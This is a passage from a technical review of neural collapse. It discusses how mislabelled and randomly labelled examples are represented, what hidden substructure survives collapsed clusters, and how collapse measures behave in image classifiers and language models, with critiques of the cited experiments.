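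The explanation depends on measuring memorisation as an absolute distance. An example that moves all the way to the wrong class counts as less memorised if the classes are closer together, even if the network fits its label just as well. Halving every feature and doubling the classifier weights would halve the measured memorisation without changing any decision. Dividing the measure by D, the distance between the classes, would show whether label smoothing makes mislabelled examples move a smaller fraction of the way or only brings the classes closer together.

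Nguyen and colleagues also trained larger networks on all ten classes. These are the test accuracies of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

| η | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| 0.1 | 70.9% | 71.8% |
| 0.2 | 61.4% | 63.7% |
| 0.3 | 52.5% | 55.3% |

Across two architectures, four datasets and three noise levels, label smoothing had a higher average than cross-entropy in all 24 comparisons, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Without added noise, cross-entropy was better in three of eight comparisons. The results fit the model's prediction that label smoothing helps when labels are noisy, but they don't show that less spread caused the improvement.

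### Where mislabelled images end up

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate their model with an MNIST network in which the average position of the mislabelled training images is close to the centre of the class they were wrongly assigned. The positions of individual images could still differ widely.

Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise. For each mislabelled image, they compared its distance to the mean of all images with its given label and its distance to the mean of all images in its true class. The share of mislabelled images closer to the mean for their given label rose from 29.0% after the first of the network's four stages to 99.7% after the last. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 28.3% to 98.9%.

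This comparison shows which mean an image is closer to, but not whether the image has reached it. Suppose the correctly labelled images sit at the corners of a simplex, the errors are spread evenly over the classes, and every mislabelled image has moved the same fraction of the way from the corner for its true class to the corner for its given class. Mislabelled images are then closer to the mean for their given label once they pass the halfway point, so a network would score 100% whether it moved them 51% of the way or all the way.

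Other work suggests that some networks do not collapse fully. *Learning with Neighbor Consistency for Noisy Labels* (2022) compares the similarity between features of correctly and incorrectly labelled training images in an ordinary network. The distributions overlap but are not identical, so the features still contain some information about which labels are wrong. They would contain none if every image were exactly at the point for its given label.

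*Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) proposes a stricter test, which is to find a mislabelled image's nearest neighbours among the correctly labelled training images and check whether most of them share its true class. The paper hypothesises that they do in networks that generalise better. If the mislabelled image had fully joined the cluster for its given label, most of these neighbours would have that label instead.

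Whether mislabelled images sit closer to their true class or to the class they were labelled as also depends on the layer. In Fan and Li's ResNet-18, most were closer to their true class early in the network, but nearly all were closer to their labelled class by the end. This agrees with the memorisation ratios that Zhou and colleagues measured in ResNets, which passed 1 only in the last few layers.

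### The Topo² preprint

*Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels* (Zhang, Liu and Wang, preprint, August 2026) disputes that mislabelled images join the clusters for their given labels. It introduces a set of measurements called Topo² and reports that mislabelled examples "stay scattered in class space", outside the structure of the classes, even though the networks fit about 99.9% of the wrong labels. With 40% of the labels wrong, its measure of variation within classes was between 2.06 and 2.30, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 after training on correct labels.

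The theory predicts values near zero if a flexible network is trained for long enough, but only when we group the training images by the labels used in training. The preprint does not state whether it grouped them by those labels or by true class. The choice makes a large difference, so these numbers, which are not near zero, may not contradict the theory.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, 40% of the labels are wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes. Suppose also that every image has collapsed exactly onto the point for its given label, and that these points form a simplex with vectors of length 1. If we group the images by given label, the variability ratio is zero. If we group them by true class, 60% of each class is at its own point and the rest is spread over the other nine. The mean of each true class is then only 0.56 from the global mean, a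 squared distance of 0.31. The variation within classes is 0.69, so the ratio is 2.24, or 2.02 by the covariance formula.

Complete collapse onto the given labels would therefore give almost the same values as the preprint's if the images had been grouped by true class. The class means would also keep their symmetric arrangement, as Zhang, Liu and Wang observed.

Incomplete collapse explains the reported values less well if the images were grouped by given label. Even if every mislabelled image stopped halfway between its true and given classes, the variability ratio would be only about 0.29. A value above 2 would require far more spread, perhaps in directions that the classifier ignores. The reported values are therefore weak evidence against full collapse, and may even support it. Repeating the measurement with both groupings would settle the question.

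### Training time and capacity

Training time could still explain why some studies find mislabelled images between clusters. A network fits a wrong label as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary, but the image may still be far from the centre of its new cluster. In a run on SVHN with 40% wrong labels, Zhang, Liu and Wang found that test accuracy peaked around epoch 50, while the fraction of wrong labels fitted approached 99% only towards the end of 300 epochs. Images measured soon after the network fits their wrong labels could therefore be scattered, but move closer to their given class with more training.

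A network's capacity also affects how much memorising costs. Zhang, Liu and Wang first trained networks without any loss on the mislabelled examples, which requires knowing which labels are wrong. These networks fitted almost none of the wrong labels and reached about 91% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96% on SVHN. The researchers then added mislabelled examples to the training loss and described the fall in accuracy by

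test accuracy = A − C · f · η/(1 − η).

Here A is the accuracy without memorisation, f is the fraction of the wrong labels that the network fits, η is the fraction of all labels that are wrong, and C is a constant unrelated to the one in Nguyen and colleagues' model. With A = 0.92, C = 0.38 and half the labels wrong, fitting all the wrong labels lowers accuracy to 0.54. When the researchers widened the CIFAR-10 network from half to double its standard width, C fell from 0.47 to 0.34, so wider networks lost less accuracy for the same amount of memorisation.

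They trace this loss of accuracy to movement in the features of correctly labelled examples. This resembles dilation, in which moving mislabelled examples also disturbs the features of other images. The formula is less reliable at low noise. At η = 0.2, the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 was about 31% more than it predicted. The results for several settings also come from a single training run.

The loss of test accuracy caused by wrong labels is largely reversible. When Zhang, Liu and Wang took a network trained on SVHN with some wrong labels and continued training it on only the correctly labelled examples, the fraction of wrong labels it fitted dropped from 99.9% to 11%, and test accuracy rose from 63% to 92%. When they instead continued training a CIFAR-10 network on only the mislabelled examples, test accuracy fell from 92% to 4%. Correct labels therefore maintain the rule the network has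 learned for classifying new images, as well as adding examples to the clusters.

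## Reusable structure inside and beneath collapsed clusters

A network can classify photographs as animals or objects perfectly even if its features don't distinguish cats from horses. Hui and colleagues show that complete collapse would have this effect. Suppose a network is trained on two labels, each covering five of ten equally common types of image, and the features of every image, including new ones, land on one of two points. Any classifier that uses these features can give at most two different answers, one for each point. It can therefore be right about at most two of the ten types, which limits its accuracy on the ten-way task to 20%.

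Weak held-out collapse is enough for this argument, since it doesn't matter which images land on which point, but the collapse must be exact. If the features only come close to the two points, the 20% limit no longer applies, because a new classifier may use the small differences that remain. Hui and colleagues never observed exact collapse on new images, so only experiments can show how much of this information real networks lose.

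### Fine-tuning from collapsed checkpoints

Hui and colleagues trained networks on two broad classes, saving checkpoints throughout. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint on the narrower classes by replacing the last layer and training all the weights further.

For MNIST, they trained a perceptron with three hidden layers of 1,024 units to separate odd digits from even ones, using 1,000 images. They fine-tuned it to recognise all ten digits with 500 other images and tested it on 100. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet18 on 20,000 images to separate vehicles (aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks) from animals (birds, cats, frogs and horses). They fine-tuned it to recognise all eight classes with another 10,000 images and tested it on 2,000.

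In both experiments, checkpoints with tighter training clusters reached lower accuracy after fine-tuning. Hui and colleagues conclude that more collapse produced worse features.

However, the checkpoints also differed in how long they had trained, and long training on a two-class task could make a network harder to adapt for reasons other than collapse. The first stage lasted 100,000 steps. If each step used 128 images, as in the paper's other experiments, the MNIST network trained on each of its 1,000 images about 12,800 times. A cleaner test would compare networks with different degrees of collapse after the same amount of training.

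The MNIST results are also imprecise, because with 100 test images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points. For each checkpoint, Hui and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the best test accuracy, which makes the results slightly too high.

Fine-tuning changes the features, so these results measure how good a starting point each checkpoint was rather than what its features contained. Hui and colleagues left out results for linear classifiers trained on the frozen features because those classifiers transferred much worse than fine-tuned networks.

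### Ten classes inside five clusters

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for the lost classes directly. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. The usual measures showed collapse into five clusters in a simplex arrangement. Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the ten original classes from the last-layer features, without using the original training labels:

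1. They took the features of the training images in each merged class and reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbours together.
2. They used k-means to split each merged class into two clusters, which gave every training image one of ten reconstructed labels.
3. They trained a linear classifier on the original, unreduced features to predict the reconstructed labels.
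4. They tested this classifier on the CIFAR-10 test set with its true labels. The clusters had no names, so they tried every way of matching them to the classes and reported the best.

The linear classifier classified over 93% of the test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If every image had landed exactly on one of five points, accuracy could not have exceeded 50%, by Hui and colleagues' argument. Choosing the best match can't explain the difference, because it would have added only about one percentage point to 50% if the clusters within each pair had been unrelated to the true classes. Spurious clusters, which t-SNE can produce, would not have predicted the classes of new images.

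Yang and colleagues measured the average squared distance between the network's features for images from every pair of original classes. Early in training, images of the same original class drew together. Images from different classes that shared a merged label moved close to each other later, but even after 1,000 epochs they were still farther apart than images within a single class.

### How a small ratio can hide large differences

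The variability ratio compares the spread within each labelled class with the distance between labelled classes. Separating aeroplanes from dogs inside a merged class depends instead on how large the gap between the two groups is relative to the spread within each group.

Suppose the features are single numbers, and one merged class contains aeroplanes centred at 1.01 and dogs centred at 0.99. A second merged class has groups centred at −1.01 and −0.99, and each of the four groups has a standard deviation of 0.001. The variability ratio is about 0.0001, which looks like almost perfect collapse. Yet a boundary at 1 is ten standard deviations from the centres of both the aeroplanes and the dogs, so a new linear classifier with large enough weights could separate them almost perfectly. If training moved the centres of the merged classes to 10 and −10 without changing anything else, the ratio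 would fall to about 0.000001, but aeroplanes and dogs would be just as easy to separate.

Yang and colleagues measured collapse with the covariance formula, which can hide even more because it ignores directions in which the class means don't differ. If aeroplanes and dogs differed only in those directions, they could be far apart without affecting the measure. The merged classes had also become tight as measured by the distances between images, which do include those directions.

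To detect the hidden groups in their simulations, Yang and colleagues divide the average squared distance between images that share a label but come from different groups by the average squared distance between images from the same group. A ratio near 1 means no groups remain. In the aeroplane example, the ratio is (0.02² + 2 × 0.001²)/(2 × 0.001²), or 201.

### When the original classes remain visible

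When classes are merged under one label, how well a network still separates them depends on how similar they are. CIFAR-100's creators grouped its 100 classes into 20 broader ones. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 broader labels, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together but separate from buses, trains and pickup trucks. Crabs and lobsters also stayed mixed. When the researchers merged classes at random, the original classes were much easier to tell apart.

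The choice of which classes to merge may help reconcile the two sets of results. Hui and colleagues merged cats with horses and ships with trucks, while Yang and colleagues paired classes without regard to similarity. The first network's task therefore depended less on telling the original classes apart. The experiments also used different numbers of training images and different tests of the features, so similarity may be only part of the explanation.

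The hidden groups also depend on the architecture. Yang and colleagues found them in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in a VGG network, which failed to separate the original classes even early in training. They don't know why. Some learning rates and weight decay values also preserved the groups better than others.

In another experiment, they randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two and trained a network on the resulting 20 labels. Nothing in an image shows which half of its class it belongs to, so the network had to memorise that part of the label. Its features first formed ten clusters and later separated into 20, but the two halves of a class remained closer together than unrelated classes. The free-features model predicts equal distances between all 20 clusters because its features don't depend on the images.

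Yang and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can keep such groups apart in a simple network with one hidden layer. The data form four well-separated clusters, two for each label. After a certain number of steps, the features of two examples from the same cluster are much closer together than those of examples from different clusters with the same label. The proof requires data with very many dimensions, about 1.8 million for 100 training examples in their example settings. It also covers only a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't show whether the groups stay apart indefinitely.

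Leftover variation isn't always reusable. Becker and colleagues used random-label heads to show that features can also hold details that identify individual training images. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024) reports a similar result, in which the head's accuracy kept rising after the main network's training accuracy approached 100%. A network could have plenty of this variation without keeping any useful subclasses. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on new images.

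### Reusable features under random labels

Classes made from random labels have no real subclasses to preserve, but the photographs still show objects such as frogs and trucks. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network can learn to recognise these objects while it memorises random labels. Their networks used a ResNet18 or VGG11 without its final layer as an encoder, which turned each image into features. A projector with one hidden layer then turned those features into class scores.

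The researchers gave each training image a random label and trained networks with and without data augmentation. The augmentation cropped and flipped images, changed their colours and sometimes made them grey, but each image kept its random label. The researchers also used mixup, which blends two images and combines their labels in the same proportions. In both cases, the networks fit every random label on the original training images.

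To test the encoder, the team froze it and computed features for the training images, this time with their true labels. They classified each test image by a vote among the 20 training images with the closest features. They also trained linear classifiers on the frozen features. The true labels played no part in training the encoder on random labels. The results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Encoder | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Linear classifier accuracy |
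|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| Random labels, no augmentation | 12.4% | 29.8% |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| True labels, no augmentation | 83.6% | 83.9% |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3% | 92.5% |

Without augmentation, training on random labels made the features worse than those of an untrained network. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) also reports that networks trained on fully random labels can learn less informative features than those of untrained networks.

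With augmentation, the encoder was far better than an untrained one but still worse than encoders trained on true labels. The ResNet18 showed the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where nearest-neighbour accuracy was 16.6% without training and 42.7% after training on random labels with augmentation. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy rose from 4.6% to 33.4%. Features learned from random labels on CIFAR-10 also helped classify images from CIFAR-100 and STL-10.

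### Memorisation in the final layers

Anagnostidis and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour test at each stage of the network, once with the true labels and once with the random ones. In networks trained with augmentation, the encoder's features predicted the true classes well but the random labels no better than guessing. In the projector, the random labels became easy to predict and accuracy on the true classes fell sharply.

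Without augmentation, the damage began in earlier layers. Nearest-neighbour accuracy on the true classes stayed above 30% in the early stages of the ResNet but fell to 12.4% by the end of the encoder.

These experiments show that a network can memorise labels at the top and still have useful features further down. They don't show that reusable features and complete collapse occurred in the same layer. The features that neural collapse describes as last-layer features are in the projector's hidden layer here, and Anagnostidis and colleagues didn't measure how tightly those features clustered. They trained with squared error and no weight decay, so theory doesn't guarantee collapse there either.

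### Why augmentation changes what the network learns

For squared error, the loss on the altered versions of an image splits into two parts. Let f(Tx) be the network's output for a version Tx of image x, f̄(x) the average output over all versions, and y the label as a vector. Then

average of |f(Tx) − y|² = average of |f(Tx) − f̄(x)|² + |f̄(x) − y|².

The first term on the right doesn't contain the label. Training lowers this term by giving all versions of an image the same output, whether the label is true or random. Methods that learn features without labels often minimise a similar quantity. The formula describes only the output, so it doesn't explain why the encoder's features also become similar across versions of an image.

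In the experiments, training with augmentation made a network's representations of different versions of the same image more similar, even when the labels were random. Anagnostidis and colleagues divided the average distance between two versions of an image by its average distance to other images. This ratio was 0.99 after training on random labels without augmentation, 0.68 after training on random labels with augmentation, and 0.69 after training on true labels with augmentation.

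A further experiment shows that keeping the true class the same across versions isn't enough. Instead of altering 1,000 randomly labelled images, the researchers paired each one with 50 different photographs of the same true class and gave all 50 that image's random label. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was only 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for altered versions of the original images. With true labels, the different photographs did better than the altered versions, at 82.7% against 69.7%.

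Anagnostidis and colleagues explain this by the limits of memorisation. A ResNet18 can memorise 50,000 unrelated photographs, so it can fit them without finding what they share. Augmentation produces far more versions than it can memorise one by one. When each version had its own random label and there were enough versions, the network could not fit them within 980,000 steps. When all versions of an image shared a label, the network could fit them by learning to ignore crops and colour changes, which also helps it recognise a frog in a new photograph. Its features improved as the number of versions grew.

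This kind of learning was slow. In one run, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on true classes improved for about 3,000 epochs, and then both improved quickly. Researchers running a shorter experiment might have concluded that the network could neither memorise the labels nor learn anything useful.

### Two separate questions

The two ResNet18 encoders trained on random labels show that memorisation and feature reusability have to be assessed separately. Both networks memorised all their random labels, and their predictions for new images are useless because the labels mean nothing. Training and test accuracy therefore don't distinguish them, but one encoder supports 76.2% accuracy on the true classes and the other 12.4%.

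Conversely, a network trained to separate animals from objects may generalise perfectly on that task but have features that can't distinguish a cat from a horse. Test accuracy on the training task shows whether the network learned that task, but testing its features on a new task requires labels for the new one.

Measuring collapse on the training set doesn't answer either question, because tight clusters can form around true or memorised labels. These clusters can contain small subclasses, as in Yang and colleagues' networks, or earlier layers can have much more useful features than the collapsed layer.

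### Loosening or tightening clusters on purpose

Lower layers usually keep more of the variation that the last layer loses. In a preliminary MNIST experiment, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, and the first layer collapsed least. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) use this difference between layers in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They want loose clusters for transfer to new classes and tight clusters for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which belong to none of the training classes.

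They add a projector to an encoder, and discourage collapse in the encoder while encouraging it in the projector. The encoder's penalty is the average of −log(distance from each feature vector to the nearest other one in the batch), with every vector scaled to length 1. This penalty grows without limit as two feature vectors merge. They also replace batch normalisation, which adjusts a layer's outputs using the other images in the batch, with a method that treats each image separately. To encourage collapse in the projector, they freeze its weights in a simplex arrangement.

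They trained VGG17 networks on 100 classes from ImageNet and tested them on eight other datasets, including flowers, birds and aircraft. Transfer error is the error of a new classifier trained on the frozen features. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

| Features | Collapse measure (lower is tighter) | Transfer error | Detection error |
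|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| New method, encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| New method, projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |

The new network is better at both tasks if it uses the encoder for transfer and the projector for detection. Its error on the original 100 classes is 12.6%, close to the ordinary network's 12.2%. Across the layers of a VGG17, tighter clusters also correlated with better detection (0.77) and worse transfer (−0.60).

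Comparing layers doesn't isolate the effect of collapse. The projector computes its features from the encoder's, so it can't recover image information that the encoder has lost. A later layer could therefore transfer worse even without tight clusters.

Other results from Harun and colleagues also suggest that collapse is only part of the explanation. When they applied their method but kept batch normalisation, transfer error was 52.0%, worse than in the ordinary network. The improvement in transfer for VGG17 therefore depended on changing the normalisation, which may help for reasons other than collapse. A projector with one layer instead of two had slightly tighter clusters (0.375), but its detection error was 87.4%. In a small vision transformer, detection error fell from 90.2% to 83.2% even though the projector's clusters were looser than the ordinary network's. Transfer error hardly changed.

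The direction of the remaining variation may matter more than its total amount. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that features learned without labels can transfer from a few examples if they vary little within each new class along the directions that separate those classes, even if they vary widely in other directions. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) measures within-class variance only in the directions the classifier uses, to avoid penalising variation that can't affect its decisions. This measure suits the original task, but a different task may need the variation it leaves out.

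In practice, training may often stop before collapse does much harm. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) studies why replacing only a network's last layer, using held-out data, can correct its errors on under-represented groups. On two image and two text datasets, it found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. The collapse measures for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

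The benefit of stopping before collapse may also be small. Li and colleagues found that limiting collapse to some extent during pre-training improved transfer. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) cites this finding and tests a related idea. It adds a processing stage between a frozen network and a new classifier, and stops training that stage before its features collapse. Over eight training runs, this raised average accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points compared with training to the maximum length.

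## Collapse in language models

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the tokens (words or parts of words) in its vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, called the context, it assigns each token a probability of coming next. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) measured all four properties of neural collapse in language models, even though next-token prediction breaks the conditions under which collapse normally develops.

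### Four broken conditions

A simplex of C class means needs C − 1 feature dimensions. In a language model, each vocabulary token is a class. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000, far more than the number of features in either model's last layer. Their class means therefore can't form a simplex, but they can spread out evenly over a sphere, which is called hyperspherical uniformity.

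Token frequencies are also very unequal. In TinyStories, the collection of machine-written children's stories that Wu and Papyan used, a token occurs about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. Neither problem rules out variability collapse, because the averaging argument for free features works for classes of any size and in any number of dimensions.

A more serious problem is that the same context can have several continuations. Over half the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of these continue with a comma. A network gives identical contexts identical features, so its best prediction gives the comma a probability of 0.75. This leaves an average loss of at least 0.56 on that prediction, however long the network trains. In other contexts the comma may be 99% certain, which requires different scores and therefore different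 features, so a model that predicts well has to spread out the features of contexts that precede the same token.

If the features of every context exactly equalled the mean for its next token, and the means were all different, the features would determine the next token. When several words are plausible, a model cannot achieve this on new text, and could achieve it on training text only by memorising which word came next.

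Language models also rarely train for more than a few epochs, so they stop long before the terminal phase. A model that makes a single pass trains on each example only once, so its features for training text should resemble those for new text. The gap between training-set and held-out collapse is therefore probably much smaller than in image classifiers.

### Measuring collapse on TinyStories

Wu and Papyan trained 230 transformers with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. The models had 1 to 12 layers and 64 to 1,024 last-layer features, and most trained for 1, 3 or 10 epochs. The training text contains about 470 million token predictions and 29,233 different tokens. The class mean for a token is the average feature vector of all training contexts that precede it.

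For variability collapse, they averaged a version of the class-distance normalised variance (CDNV) over all pairs of tokens:

(σ_c² + σ_c'²) / (2 |μ_c − μ_c'|⁴),

where μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of token c's features. Wu and Papyan replaced the usual square of the distance between means with the fourth power to give more weight to pairs of tokens that are hard to separate.

They also measured how much the lengths of the class means varied, how much the angles between them varied, and how evenly the means spread over a sphere. For the classifier, they measured the cosine between each token's weight vector and its class mean, and how much this cosine varied between tokens. They also counted how often the classifier and the nearest-class-mean rule chose the same token. They measured this agreement on validation text, but computed the class means and variances from training text.

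The variability measure fell sharply as models became wider and were trained for longer, while depth had less effect. The class means became more equal in length and spread more evenly over the sphere. But the angles between them became less equal in larger models, and the weight vectors did not align better with the means. Agreement between the two decision rules generally improved with size and training.

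Part of the fall in variability may come from the fourth power in the denominator. If every feature vector doubles in length, the variances grow fourfold and the denominator sixteenfold, so the measure drops to a quarter even though the clusters are no tighter relative to the gaps between them. Wu and Papyan found that class means got longer with width and training. The preprint *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) describes this error in an earlier version of the same work. With the fourth power, variability seemed to improve 145-fold with model size within one model family, but the improvement disappeared with the ordinary CDNV. Abrahao did not reanalyse the TinyStories models, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

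The average cosine between class means is also weak evidence of collapse. Abrahao points out that vectors sum to zero when measured from their own average, so if they are equally long, their average cosine is exactly −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. For 29,233 tokens this is about −0.00003, whatever the model has learned. An average near zero, such as the plateau of about 0.001 that Wu and Papyan observed, is therefore little evidence of learned structure.

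### Correlation with validation loss

Across all the models, most measures of collapse improved as validation loss fell. Larger models do better on both, so model size alone could explain this pattern. To control for size, Wu and Papyan compared 21 models with two layers and 768 features, each trained for one epoch with the data in a different order. R² is the share of the variation in validation loss that a straight-line fit to the collapse measure explains.

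| Measure | R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Variability collapse | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of class means | 0.03 | 0.487 |
| Equal angles between class means | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Hyperspherical uniformity | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of weights with class means | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Uniformity of that alignment | 0.00 | 0.978 |
| Agreement with nearest class mean | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

The evidence for variability collapse is weak. Its R² corresponds to an absolute correlation of about 0.44, and with 21 models the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.73. Running seven tests also makes it more likely that at least one passes by chance. If we divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by seven to correct for this, only hyperspherical uniformity, alignment and agreement pass.

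The uniformity of the alignment correlated with validation loss across all the models, but not at all among models of the same size, which shows why controlling for size matters. Agreement had the strongest correlation, but it may partly measure the same thing as validation loss, because the two decision rules are more likely to agree when the model is confident.

Wu and Papyan conclude that collapse is "possibly a factor of generalization in its own right". Their results show that some measures of collapse track validation loss among small models of one design trained on real stories, but not that collapse lowers the loss. After one epoch the models were probably still improving, so a lucky data order could have sped up learning in general, which would have both lowered the loss and increased collapse. Training and validation loss should also be close after a single pass, so validation loss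 mostly measures how much the model has learned, not how much worse it does on new text than on its training text.

The correlations also cannot show whether collapse separates learning from memorisation, because none of the models were trained on random targets. A collapse measure could correctly rank models trained on real text and still look just as good in a model that had only memorised, as happens in image classifiers.

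### The missing shuffled-target experiment

No published study seems to have measured collapse in a language model trained on shuffled or random next tokens. The closest is the LSTM experiment in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, which measures the rank of weight matrices, not how features cluster.

A random-label experiment on a language model would need a different design from the one for images. In ordinary training, each target token becomes part of the next context, so shuffling the text would scramble the inputs as well as the targets. Researchers would have to keep the contexts intact and replace only the targets.

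They would also need less text and more epochs. If each random target carried 8 bits, fitting all 470 million in TinyStories would require storing about 3.8 billion bits. That is 18 bits for each parameter of Wu and Papyan's largest model, more than a 16-bit number can hold. In a single pass through the text, a model would mostly learn how common each token is. Finding no collapse under those conditions would not show that models that memorise their targets do not collapse.

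### Semantic groups that form and fade

A context can have conflicting continuations in the training data only if it repeats, and long contexts almost never repeat. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, argue that most next-token training therefore resembles classification with one label per example. Many words could follow "Mary broke the", but if the story before it occurs only once, the training data show only one continuation in that context, such as "vase".

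With balanced classes and enough dimensions, the free-features model predicts that contexts before "vase" end up as far from contexts before "cup" as from contexts before "yesterday". Yet language models clearly learn that some contexts call for similar words. When contexts repeat, the next words they have in common can explain this. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, link the geometry of features to the pattern of which words follow which contexts. This explanation doesn't apply to contexts that occur only once, because each has a single next word, so those followed by different words have none in common.

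To find out where the similarity comes from, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 examples consists of a unique ID, a shade of colour and a variant of a shape. For example, given "768, dark red, small circle", the model must predict the single token "red-circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight labels, and nothing in the labels indicates that "red-circle" and "red-square" are related.

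The researchers compared the inner products between last-layer features with two predictions. The semantic prediction is the number of attributes that two examples share (0, 1 or 2), while the collapsed prediction depends only on whether their labels match. By epoch 30, the largest model's features reflected the shared attributes, and for some models the correlation with the semantic prediction came close to 1. Over 10,000 epochs this correlation declined, and the features moved towards the collapsed arrangement. The largest models showed both stages most clearly.

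These correlations need a baseline because the two predictions overlap. For eight equal classes, the predictions have a correlation of 0.71, so even a fully collapsed network would score 0.71 on the semantic prediction. Zhao and colleagues dealt with this overlap by repeating the analysis on pairs of examples with different labels. The semantic structure still strengthened early and weakened later.

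In the second language, the classes of the subject and verb determine the class of the object, and some verb classes are much more common than others. The third language has nested phrases, and a word's position in the tree determines the category of the next token. Semantic structure appeared early in both languages, and some of it still remained after 10,000 epochs. In the third language it peaked later, and models with only 8 or 16 features kept more of it. The 8-feature models could not have collapsed fully, because eight features are too few for a simplex of the 16 labels in that experiment.

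### Why shared attributes come first

Zhao and colleagues use a simpler model to help explain the order. It adds up one learned vector for each token in the context and scales the sum to length 1. They freeze the classifier as a simplex and analyse the first step of gradient descent from a nearly neutral start.

Every red example updates the vector for "red", but only one example updates the vector for each ID. With m examples per label, the first step moves a red circle towards the weight vector for "red-circle" by an amount proportional to 2m + 1, and towards the weight vector of every label that shares one attribute by an amount proportional to m. For m = 100, the amounts are proportional to 201 for the same label, 100 for labels that share one attribute and 0 for labels that share none. The first step therefore nearly reproduces the semantic pattern of 2, 1 and 0.

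With the ID vectors, training can still place each example anywhere, as in the free-features model. Zhao and colleagues prove that if gradient descent reaches a global minimum, the features form a simplex. This result requires scaling to length 1; without it, the semantic structure remains even at convergence.

The transformers had at most 8 layers and 256 features and made one prediction per example. They trained for thousands of epochs on data with no natural text, so the experiments don't show whether semantic structure would fade in ordinary pretraining. Zhao and colleagues measured only training examples and left the connection with generalisation to future work. In the first language, earlier layers could keep the semantic structure after the last layer had largely lost it, much as image classifiers can keep fine structure below a collapsed layer.

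### Pretrained models

Real language models seem to be far from collapse. Abrahao examined 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using Wikipedia text and features from one layer below the last. In 13 of the models, 79–91% of the variance was among contexts that shared the same next token. For the largest Pythia model the share was 88.5%, which gives a variability ratio of about 7.7 with tokens weighted by frequency. The share showed no consistent trend with model size.

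Abrahao argues that this variation stores information about the context and is not unfinished collapse. Suppose a category contains two tokens, a and b. Let q be the probability that the model gives to a when it must choose between them, q̄ the average of q over contexts, and I the information that the context provides about the choice. If the weight vectors of a and b differ by at most R, then

spread of features within the category ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

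For example, if q is 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the rest, I is 0.37 and the spread must be at least 1.47/R². The bound is loose, since the relevant spread was typically 21 times the minimum across 286 pairs of tokens.

This bound is compatible with collapse at the level of single tokens, despite the preprint's title. All contexts before *a* could share one point and all contexts before *b* another, and the category would still have the required spread. Token-level collapse doesn't occur on new text because the context rarely determines the next word.

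Abrahao also tracked semantic structure through pretraining by grouping tokens into ten categories and measuring the share of variance that lay between categories. In Pythia models, this share peaked at 0.15–0.21 within the first thousand steps and later fell to about 0.06. In four of six model sizes, it then rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In OLMo-2-1B, a model from another family, the share similarly fell from 0.20 early in training to 0.08, then rose to 0.12.

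This partial recovery differs from the lasting decline in the artificial languages, but the results are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues repeated a small dataset thousands of times and knew the true attributes, while Abrahao used public checkpoints and categories derived from each model's final features. Those categories could favour late checkpoints. But OLMo-2 showed the same fall and recovery when Abrahao grouped tokens by part of speech instead, so the choice of categories does not explain the whole pattern.
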